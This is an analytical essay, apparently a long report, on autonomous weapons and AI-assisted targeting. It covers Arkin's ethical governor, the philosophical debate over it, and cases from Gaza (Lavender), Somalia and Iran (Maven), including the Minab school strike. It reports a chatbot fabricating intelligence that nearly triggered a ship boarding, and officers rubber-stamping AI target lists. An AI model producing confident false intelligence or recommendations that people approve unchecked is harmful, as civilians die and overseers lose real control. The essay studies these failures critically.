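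The published figures differ somewhat. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, counted the same 1,320 soldiers' answers and found that 13% had damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked someone. They found that 44% said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's figure implies 55%. In both counts, about half did not say they would report it.

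The survey supports Arkin's point about anger, which he says robots would not feel. It provides much less evidence about killing, since the misconduct it counted was mostly damaging property, hitting people and insulting them. Some of the soldiers who did not agree that they would report misconduct may have been undecided rather than unwilling. The survey can show that there is room for improvement in soldiers' conduct, but it covered only people, so it can't show that robots would do better.

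Ethics training for soldiers was also a cheaper remedy to try. Between December 2007 and January 2008, American commanders in Iraq gave their troops 60 to 90 minutes of it, in which unit leaders showed and discussed clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 from the same brigade about three months after it. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%.

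Some of this improvement may have had other causes. There was no untrained brigade for comparison, and soldiers who had recently heard a lecture on ethics may have known which answers their leaders wanted. But even half the effect would be a lot for 90 minutes of training. Arkin compares future robots with the soldiers of 2006, and a fairer comparison would allow the soldiers to improve too.

Arkin also treats many soldiers' failure to shoot as a human shortcoming. He cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall collected the data he described. If the claim is true, it is a strange one to use in an argument for sparing civilians, because soldiers' reluctance to kill may save lives even if their army doesn't want it.

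### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and his colleagues also designed software to put the idea into practice. They called it the "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the part of a robot that proposes attacks and the part that carries them out, and it can alter or block an attack but not start one. They tried it on a simulated drone, where it worked roughly as follows.

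1. The drone's control software proposes an attack. A person must already have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.
2. The governor turns data from sensors and maps into simple statements, such as "the target is near a hospital". It also checks how certain the drone is about what the target is. If the certainty is below a threshold chosen before the mission, the drone may not attack, though it could move to get a better view.
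3. The governor checks its prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in its long-term memory, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission.
4. It looks for an obligation. At least one of the mission's rules must require the attack, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Otherwise the drone may not fire, even if firing would be lawful.
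5. It estimates civilian harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, it compares the points from which the drone could destroy the target, rules out any that would break a prohibition, and picks the one that would do the least harm. If that is still too much harm for a target of this importance, it tries the next weapon.
6. If a weapon passes, the drone fires. If none does, the governor blocks the attack and reports why.

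The best feature of this design is that an attack has to pass every check. In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral and proposed to attack them. The governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a way to bomb the convoy that would not damage either building but might kill the people in the taxi.

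The rules are also easy to inspect. After a bad strike, an investigator could see which ones the governor had applied. But the governor applies the rules to whatever the sensors report, so if the drone mistakes a wedding party for a convoy, the governor will apply the rule about convoys. Arkin admits that nobody has yet built software good enough at telling combatants from noncombatants, and that it is too early to know whether the project will succeed.

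### One strike, and the numbers behind it

Suppose a drone finds three pickup trucks near a farmhouse. It calculates a 92% probability that they are an armed convoy, which is above the 90% threshold. A clinic is 400 metres away, outside the 300-metre radius in which the mission's rules forbid attacks. Another rule requires attacks on convoys in this valley, so the governor next estimates civilian harm.

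The drone has a bomb and a missile, and four civilians are thought to live in the farmhouse. From the best release point, the bomb would give each of them a 50% chance of dying, for an average of 2 deaths. The missile would give each a 10% chance, for an average of 0.4. Planners have rated the convoy's military necessity as 2 on Arkin's scale of 1 to 5, which allows "low" civilian harm at most. They have defined "low" as an average of less than one death, and "medium" as one to five. The governor therefore rejects the bomb and fires the missile.

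In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which settles what matters and how much. The distinction is a useful way to sort these numbers, and the strike depends on both prediction and judgement. They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, which makes human judgement more important.

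| Number in the example | Kind | What a different number would do |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is 92% certain | Prediction | 89%: no attack |
| The threshold is 90% | Judgement | 95%: no attack |
| No attacks within 300 metres of a clinic | Judgement | 500 metres: no attack |
| Four people live in the farmhouse | Prediction | Twelve people: no attack |
| Military necessity is 2 | Judgement | 3: the drone drops the bomb |
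| "Low" harm is less than one death on average | Judgement | Less than 0.3: no attack |

Better AI could improve the predictions, but it couldn't determine how many civilian deaths destroying a convoy would justify. Someone has to set that number, and small changes to it can change who dies. For targets with a necessity rating of 5, the table in Arkin's prototype permits even "high" civilian harm and sets no upper limit. He and his colleagues meant these values only as illustrations. Still, with a table like this one, an officer could disable the proportionality check by rating every target 5, without changing the software.

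The prototype governor also doesn't count the civilians who might die if the target is misidentified, because it treats any target that passes the threshold as an enemy. The drone is 92% certain, so if that figure is accurate, there is an 8% chance that the people in the trucks are not fighters. Suppose there are 12 of them, all civilians if the drone is wrong, and the missile would kill each with a probability of 75%. This adds 12 × 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.72 expected civilian deaths to the 0.4 expected in the farmhouse. The total is 1.12, which is no longer "low", so the drone should not have fired.

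So the governor still relies on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier. Lawyers and officers can argue for a week about the right threshold without being under fire. However, they have never seen this farmhouse. If children start playing beside the trucks and the drone doesn't recognise them as children, nobody with the power to change the numbers will know.

### Heller and the soldier who doesn't exist

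Critics often reply to Arkin that machines lack human understanding and compassion. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks these critics are comparing machines with a soldier who doesn't exist. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he describes this soldier as someone who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls anger and fear, and does what they mean to do.

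Heller contrasts this with decades of psychological research showing that real people are overconfident, rely on stereotypes, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and get worse under stress. He also argues that compassion is a poor reason to prefer soldiers, because the laws of war don't depend on it, it can lead to bad decisions, and soldiers also feel anger, which does more harm than compassion does good. He concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers ever will.

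Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that Heller makes a similar mistake about machines. They deny that serious critics think soldiers are good or rational, and they want to compare people with autonomous weapons as those weapons actually perform. They note that such systems often learn from data that is incomplete, artificial or unsuited to the task.

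Each side is right to criticise the other's comparison. The psychology Heller cites is good evidence that people are unreliable, but it can't show when machines will be better. His claim that this is "only a matter of time" is a forecast, though AI's quick improvement since then supports it. Schwarz and Renic's claim that AI is useful mainly for narrow, clearly defined tasks was already doubtful in 2025 and looks more doubtful now. But Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency even in recent models, and a weapon needs consistency to obey the law every time.

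Heller also thinks recognising combatants and surrenders takes "little more than object recognition". This is plausible for a tank, but less so for the ICRC's example of a soldier laying down a rifle.

Heller answers the moral objection by arguing that autonomous weapons only carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so a person has already decided to kill. This is hard to reconcile with his case against people. If he is right, human overconfidence and prejudice can get into the rules, and the machine will apply them everywhere. Heller could answer that people make better decisions when writing rules in an office than when under fire. That is probably true, but it is a narrower claim than that humans are the problem.

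### Can AI outperform commanders?

Arkin and Heller mostly discuss soldiers. Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, make a similar argument about commanders in three essays, the last being *Beyond Belief* (2024). In the first, they ask why so many people assume that human intuition will always be better than AI at high-stakes decisions, which they think has never been properly tested.

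Experienced firefighters can look at a burning building, remember a similar fire and quickly choose a good plan. Gerras and Hill, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, say such expert intuition needs a fairly predictable environment, repeated practice and quick, clear feedback. War rarely provides these, and commanders who make bad mistakes may not live to learn from them. When the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions about patients with those of simple statistical formulas, the formulas did at least as well.

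This is a good argument against trusting a general's gut feeling, but a weaker one for trusting AI. Formulas like those Meehl studied can draw on the records of many patients whose outcomes are known. In war, the machine often lacks good data for the same reasons that the general lacks good practice. Simulations can provide unlimited practice, but what the machine learns may be true only of the simulation. Nuclear war is the extreme case, since two nuclear powers have never fought one, and so neither a president nor a model has learned from experience how to respond to a nuclear attack.

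In their second essay, Hill and Gerras argue that even if people have better judgement, they won't be able to use it in a very fast war. They compare an officer approving AI recommendations to Lucille Ball in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who wraps chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up and ends up stuffing them into her hat. Officers might approve decisions in batches, accept whatever the AI recommends, or change its settings without permission. They would still be in the loop, but the system could work worse than one designed to run without them.

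Hill and Gerras then suggest that an AI designed to take account of risks to people "may produce more compassionate choices" than a person advised by AI. Their essay is about fast conventional war, although an editor's introduction connects the idea to nuclear weapons. Their evidence is indirect. Shane Schweitzer and others found that people saw job applicants as less human when they thought an algorithm had selected them. If officers react to targets in the same way, AI advice could make them more callous, but removing the AI would also solve that problem, as it would with automation bias.

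Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction is the better reply to the idea of a compassionate AI, especially for nuclear weapons. An AI might estimate the chance that a warning is real more accurately than a president could, but someone must still decide what to do if it is. Retaliating could kill millions without saving anyone who is about to die, so an AI told to minimise deaths might never retaliate. That would be compassionate, but an enemy who knew about it would be less deterred from attacking. Weighing those risks requires a judgment about values as well as accurate predictions. People could make that judgment in advance and program it into the machine, but they would then have to stick to it whatever happened.

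### Replies that better machines could answer

Ray Ramos's experience in combat gives him an unusual reason to distrust human judgement. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he let them fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

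Ramos still wants a person to make such decisions. He accepts that AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions between his sources, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that ground combat is too chaotic for them. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks a machine that compares pixels with patterns can't tell which.

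Ramos's own story supports his argument less than he thinks. All his sources supported the same conclusion, so a machine with the same information would probably have fired too. He needed something independent of those sources, such as a reliable display of where his own men were. Ramos says the limits of AI in close combat are structural and that more data won't remove them. But people can test, at least in part, whether a machine can tell what the child is doing. If machines were right more often than Rangers, this part of his argument would fail.

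Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law at Notre Dame, argues in *Banning Autonomous Killing* that law and ethics require a person to make the decision to kill close to the time of the attack. One reason to want this is that an officer who approves a strike on Monday can't know who will be in the house on Thursday. A machine good enough to notice every relevant change would remove that reason. But if the law requires a human decision for its own sake, as the ICRC also holds, then a machine can't comply just by making the right decision. Similarly, a defendant tried by a computer would not have had a trial by jury, even if a jury would have reached the same verdict.

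In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it is wrong to use a weapon in war if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, its commander may not have chosen the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Ramos, by contrast, immediately told his commander that he had made the decision himself.

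Heller answers that critics exaggerate this gap, and that there is no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in terms of criminal responsibility. The gap depends partly on technology, because it is widest when nobody could have predicted what the weapon would do. A commander who knows exactly how a weapon will behave and uses it anyway can fairly be blamed. Governments can also narrow the gap by naming someone to answer for each weapon, though that person may reasonably refuse the role if nobody can say when the weapon will fail.

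*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) argues that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules. This is a serious problem for Arkin's governor, which consists largely of such a list. Some later AI models learn from examples instead and can respond to cases that no rule covers. They may avoid this objection, but they lose the governor's main advantage, which is that people can read its rules.

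### Replies that would survive a perfect machine

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, also warned in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) that objections based on today's technology can become outdated. This raises the question of which objections to autonomous weapons would remain if the weapons never attacked anyone they shouldn't.

Sparrow would object to autonomous weapons even if they followed the laws of war better than soldiers do. In a 2016 paper that Heller quotes, he argues that they are wrong in themselves because they violate "respect for the humanity of our enemies". On this view, soldiers owe respect even to the people they may lawfully kill, and a machine can't give it. Heller replies that this romanticizes war, because soldiers already fire at places where they only suspect there are enemies, without knowing whom they will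 hit. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers still understand what it means to kill someone.

Most soldiers do understand what they are doing when they kill, but it is hard to see what the person under the shells gains from that. The understanding matters more clearly when it leads a soldier to hold fire, but the perfect machine is assumed to hold fire whenever it should. The remaining objection is that it is degrading to be killed by something that can't understand what it is doing, and it is hard to decide how many lives that belief is worth. If perfect machines would kill 100 civilians in a war where soldiers would kill 1,000, anyone who forbids the machines has to justify the other 900 deaths to the victims' families.

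Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise a related objection. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of an ethnic group and gets his chance when his country fights a just war against them. He kills only lawful targets, but sending him still seems wrong because he acts for terrible reasons. A machine doesn't act for good reasons either. The comparison is imperfect, since the racist surely disturbs us partly because of his hatred, and a machine has none. We may also suspect that he will break the rules when nobody is looking. Without the hatred and the suspicion, the objection seems weaker, though it may still have some force.

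Heller would say that the machine has no reasons, because the people who programmed it made the decision. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think this overlooks the machine's purpose, which is "precisely to make decisions about who should live or die". The farmhouse example suggests that both are partly right, because people chose the threshold and the value of the convoy, but nobody chose to kill the people in those three trucks.

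A more practical objection is that the people giving the orders may want civilians killed. Arkin lists reasons people kill civilians in war, including revenge, recklessness, profit, genocide and the belief that it will help to win, and says these ways of thinking are alien to AI. But several of them are often government policies, and a government can carry out those policies with weapons that don't share its motives. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that systematic violence was a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. A machine without emotions could help with that kind of killing, and it wouldn't have the reluctance that Marshall thought he had found in soldiers.

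Arkin's governor offers some protection here, because a government would need special permission to change the rules that come from the laws of war. But the same government would probably control that permission. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies expects well-designed autonomous weapons to improve the ethical use of force when used by "experienced operators well versed in the laws of armed conflict". That condition still depends on reliable people, because a weapon that carries out its orders perfectly will act unlawfully if the orders are unlawful. A machine that refused unlawful orders would be a different proposal and would raise other problems.

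Heller thinks the most persuasive objection is that autonomous weapons could make wars more common. Democracies are more willing to fight when few of their own soldiers will die, and he adds that they may also be more willing when few civilians will. Suppose a country fights three wars with soldiers, and each war kills 1,000 civilians. If machines cut the toll to 400 per war but the country then fights eight wars, 3,200 civilians die instead of 3,000. Nobody knows whether the effect would be this large, and Heller notes that most modern weapons have also tended to make wars more common. But better machines would make the problem worse, because wars are easier to start when fewer people will die in them.

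## People approving targets chosen with AI in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Arkin and his critics mostly argue about weapons that would decide for themselves. In recent wars, armies have more often used AI to propose targets, which officers then approve or reject. How much this review protects anyone depends on what the officers check, how long they spend on it, and whether they have any information that didn't come from the AI.

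### Lavender and the 20-second check

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described a system called Lavender that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham based his account on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

1. The army gave the software data on people it already knew to be militants.
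2. The software looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit gives examples of such features, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.
3. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
4. The army chose a cut-off, and people who scored above it became potential targets. At its longest, the list had 37,000 names.
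5. An officer approved each target before a strike. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on this, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

The officers checked that each target was a man because the armed wings had no women, so the check could catch a mistake only if the software had marked a woman. It would not catch the mistake if the software had marked a male policeman or a man using a militant's old phone. One source called the officers a "rubber stamp".

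The officers were mostly doing what the army wanted, so it would be misleading to call this automation bias. The army had given them general approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and didn't require them to look at the underlying intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. The Patriot crews of 2003 also deferred to their software partly because of policy.

A large army had the means to check each name for longer. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A hundred officers working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on every name in 37 days. That would have slowed the bombing at the start of the war and given some militants longer to fight or hide.

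### What a 10% error rate leaves out

According to Abraham, the army relied on Lavender because its staff had tested the software. About two weeks into the war, they checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it was right about their links to Hamas in 90% of cases. If the same error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it.

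The true number could be quite different. Even if the sample was fair, finding 10% errors among, say, 300 people is compatible with a true rate of about 6.6% to 13.4%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people.

A bigger problem is that the army moved the cut-off. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on where the army set the cut-off for being a Hamas operative. Lowering it adds people with lower scores, a larger share of whom are likely to be innocent. If the 20,000 people with the highest scores included 1,000 errors (5%), the other 17,000 would have to include 2,700 (about 16%) for the whole list to average 10%. An officer told that the error rate was 10% would be too confident about the lower-scoring people, who most needed checking.

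It is also unclear what counted as an error. The test measured links to Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. Most of that government's police and civil servants were civilians under the laws of war, so the army may have been lawfully able to attack fewer than 90% of the people marked. And if the staff checked the software against the same kind of surveillance it had learned from, they could have repeated its mistakes.

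The rate doesn't show how many people died, either. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, and when it bombed a man at home, it could kill his family and neighbours too. Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In 100 such strikes, a 10% error rate would mean ten wrongly marked men, while the lower limit of 15 would permit 1,500 other civilian deaths. Real strikes may have killed far fewer people than the limit allowed, but the limit, which people set, could still affect the number of deaths much more than the software's accuracy.

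The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, that its information systems were "merely tools for analysts", and that analysts had to check independently whether each target was lawful. Records of how long officers spent on each name could show who is right, but Israel hasn't published them. The testimony of six officers, some of it unflattering to themselves, is strong evidence that the independent checks were often not real. It is weaker evidence for exact figures such as 20 seconds, which came from one officer describing their own work.

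Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army had used its procedure for bombing individuals at home only for senior commanders, and that officers had to check each of them at length. Nobody has published an error rate for that slower, wholly human process, and it may have been no more accurate per name, but it could not have produced 37,000 names in a few weeks. Even if officers had been wrong twice as often as Lavender, a list of 500 commanders would have contained 100 mistakes instead of 3,700. If the officers are right, the software mainly made it practical to bomb thousands of junior militants at home, which the army then chose to do.

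### What Maven does

The main American system for choosing targets with AI is Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the system's two main parts. One is a set of algorithms that recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. The other, the Maven Smart System, combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text on one screen. Google left the project in 2018 after protests over its role, and the data company Palantir took over.

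Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told the Carnegie Endowment that it was meant to be a kind of Google Earth for war, in which an officer could click on a white dot and get its coordinates for a strike. She said that every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations in each region, now has Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026.

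Maven is therefore a decision-support system, though it supports several kinds of decision. An officer may use it to find a vehicle, look up what a building is, or put a thousand targets in order. Its accuracy at one task is a poor guide to its accuracy at the others. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven identified less than 30%. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate Maven is today. But the military was using Maven when its own analysts were better at recognising objects, presumably because Maven could look at far more video than they could.

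A correct detection can also lead to a wrong decision. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Helicopters killed two of them and blew off the right arm of the third, a father of five called Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians.

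Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The commander had to decide, probably very quickly, whether the people inside were a threat, and Barakat's account suggests that they weren't. Without that detection, the three men would probably have driven home. But if the vehicle had been full of fighters coming to rescue al-Baghdadi, the same detection might have saved the raiding party. More surveillance is useful only if someone can also identify what it detects, and the commander may have had no way to do that in time.

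### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

Single strikes can't show whether Maven makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. Shabibi tried to answer this question for Somalia, where the US had been fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab for over a decade. Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an air base where US special forces were stationed. Its models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, published Shabibi's analysis with The Intercept in November 2026. The analysis found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced Maven, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

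The increase in civilian deaths weakens the claim that AI targeting has already been shown to protect civilians. Maven may not have caused the increase, though, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. The War Horse reports that in 2016 the Obama administration widened the president's authority to order strikes in Somalia, so that the military no longer had to show that a target was an immediate threat to an American. The Trump administration then loosened the rules further. These changes could have increased civilian deaths even if analysts had still worked from video alone.

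The number of strikes matters too. Suppose 20 strikes kill 10 civilians in the years before an army adopts a new system, and 60 strikes kill 24 in the years after. Total deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. The system may have made each strike safer, or the army may have started attacking more isolated targets. The system may also have made strikes so easy to arrange that the army carried out three times as many, in which case it could be responsible for some of the extra deaths even if it made each strike safer.

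The best way to separate these explanations would be to compare similar strikes, under the same rules, with and without Maven. But information about which strikes used Maven is classified. Maven also reached Iraq and Syria in the same month as Somalia, so those campaigns can't easily serve as a comparison. The military may not have the information itself. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The military later accepted that his death was unintentional. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes. If that is true, the military can't use its own records to learn whether AI helps.

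Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, told The Intercept (2020) that it had not killed or wounded any civilians there in 2019. Its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of that year. At the time, it admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids.

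Those two were Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. A drone strike killed them in April 2018, and Africa Command first announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians. A Pentagon investigation, which The Intercept (2023) published, later acknowledged the deaths of a woman and a child but found that the people involved had followed standard procedures. It is not known whether Maven played any part in the strike, so people either failed to stop an attack that Maven contributed to or made the mistake on their own.

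People choosing targets without AI had already made grave mistakes in Somalia. In September 2016, more than a year before Maven arrived, a US strike killed up to 22 members of friendly forces. That is a reason not to assume that civilians would have been safe if AI had not been used.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted two missiles and 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

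The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the building had once belonged to the naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps next door. According to The Washington Post (2026), satellite images showed new walls around it by 2016 and a play area by 2017. In 2019 an American analyst wrote a note identifying it as a school. The Decoder reports that the note did not reach the people choosing targets because the military's intelligence databases weren't connected.

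The fullest account of what happened next comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which relied on people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The specialists who normally assess the risk to civilians did not look at the site.

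CNN had reported another failure in July. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders approved the strikes despite warnings in databases that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

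| Cause | What happened | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Records labelled the school as a military site, years after it had become a school | None known |
| Ignored warnings | Commanders approved targets despite alerts about old intelligence | None known |
| Staff cuts | Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | None known |
| Pace | The US planned about 1,000 targets for the first day | Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes |
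| Reliance on AI | Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Direct |

Without the old label, the other causes probably would not have mattered, at least for this school. The label was also the least unusual of the causes. If one label in 200 is wrong, a list of 1,000 targets will contain about five wrong ones, so an army that attacks this many places needs a way to find them. The warnings should have provided one, because they showed that commanders needed to check the targets again, even though they didn't identify the school.

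The effect of the staff cuts is less clear. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to the cuts and to decisions that had reduced the team's role. People whose job is to look for schools near targets might well have noticed a play area. But they might not have been able to examine every site, and commanders who bypassed one kind of warning might have bypassed theirs too.

People skipped checks because they were working fast, but that doesn't excuse them as it might excuse a ship's crew with a missile 90 seconds away. The US and Israel chose when to start the war, and buildings can't move before an attack. In ten hours, a team of fifty analysts could have looked at recent images of 1,000 targets, with one analyst spending half an hour on each. Half an hour might not have been enough to understand every site, and the US may have had reasons not to delay.

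AI's role is the least clear. Maven seems to have made the error harder to notice. If it recommended the school because the records called it a military site, the recommendation added no new evidence about the building, but an officer who saw both the label and the recommendation might have felt more certain. Faster work on target lists also left less time for anyone to check a map.

### Would people or AI have recognised the school?

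Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI probably would not have made this error. Its sources, who included former military officials, blamed the analysts who build target lists for failing to recognise changes in satellite images, and for either missing public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. AI can take in far more images and text than these analysts can, so it might have noticed that a playground had been added to a military building.

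This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that keeping AI out of targeting would have saved the children. People following the ordinary process had about nine years to correct the label after the play area became visible. One analyst recognised the school, but the organisation lost track of the analyst's note. A slower version of the same process might not have found it.

But the argument is about an AI that someone has asked to look for schools. Maven was in use, and Bloomberg reported that it recommended the site. The same technology can search old records for targets or search new images for reasons not to attack them, but the second task saves time only if someone wants to know the answer. An entirely human process would probably have done better that day if someone who hadn't seen the label had taken a fresh look at each site. An AI check of the same kind might have done as well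 with less effort.

Human approval doesn't seem to have added such a look. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that people approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. The retired general David Petraeus also said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both are probably right, and Bloomberg didn't report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. But a person can approve a strike on a building without learning that there are children in it.

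The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...". The bypassed warnings matter because an officer who is told that the information is years old, and goes ahead to save time, knowingly risks other people's lives, whereas one who has no reason to doubt that the school is a base makes a terrible mistake. The unpublished inquiry might show which officers knew about the warnings.

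### What officials have admitted and changed

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, then said he wasn't sure who was responsible, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings. By 11 March, officials were telling reporters anonymously that a preliminary inquiry had found the US at fault. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Trump said that month that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible". He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

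The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, had submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it and, according to CNN's sources, let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had said in interviews. Analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but by early July the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

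That may justify delaying blame, but it doesn't justify withholding the lessons from commanders who were still launching strikes against Iran, since they could have been using labels just as old. By 23 October the Pentagon had neither published its findings nor announced a date for doing so, and Bloomberg had reported that officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

Little is public about what the military has changed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative to use AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Comparing targets with public maps is a good idea because it would give officers evidence from outside the military's own records. But the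 military's software produced warnings before Minab, and commanders ignored them. Better warnings will help only if somebody has the time and authority to stop a strike because of them.

### How officials stopped the boarding of a Chinese ship

During the same war, a false AI-assisted report nearly led the US military to intercept a Chinese ship, but people did stop the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and describe how the analyst used AI, which Keating's retelling left out. Schuler (2026) gives the details in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

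The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

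The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Readers had learned from experience to trust standard reports because an analyst had to assemble the evidence and explain it. AI can produce the same format without that work, so readers now had less reason to trust such reports. CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying information from AI and followed different procedures.

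Officials caught the error just before the operation, while armed personnel were preparing to board. They looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and discovered what the chatbot had done. CNN doesn't name the officials or explain why they looked more closely. Central Command did not immediately comment, and Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN.

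So human oversight worked, though very late. The officials checked the original intelligence instead of rereading the report, which would have looked convincing however often they read it. Boarding a Chinese ship is also rare and obviously dangerous, which may have made somebody more careful. The school in Minab, by contrast, was one of about 1,000 targets that day. If attention makes the difference, human approval will protect people least when there are many targets and each seems routine.

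A slower process without AI would probably have done better in this case. An analyst working alone would have had to find evidence of nuclear components in the manifest or the intercepts, and apparently there was none. This isn't certain, because analysts have often drawn false conclusions from real documents. But an analyst writing the report by hand would have had to explain how anyone knew what was on the ship. The analyst could also have used the chatbot and asked it for the passage in the manifest that supported its answer.

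## Experiments comparing people and AI as checkers and decision-makers

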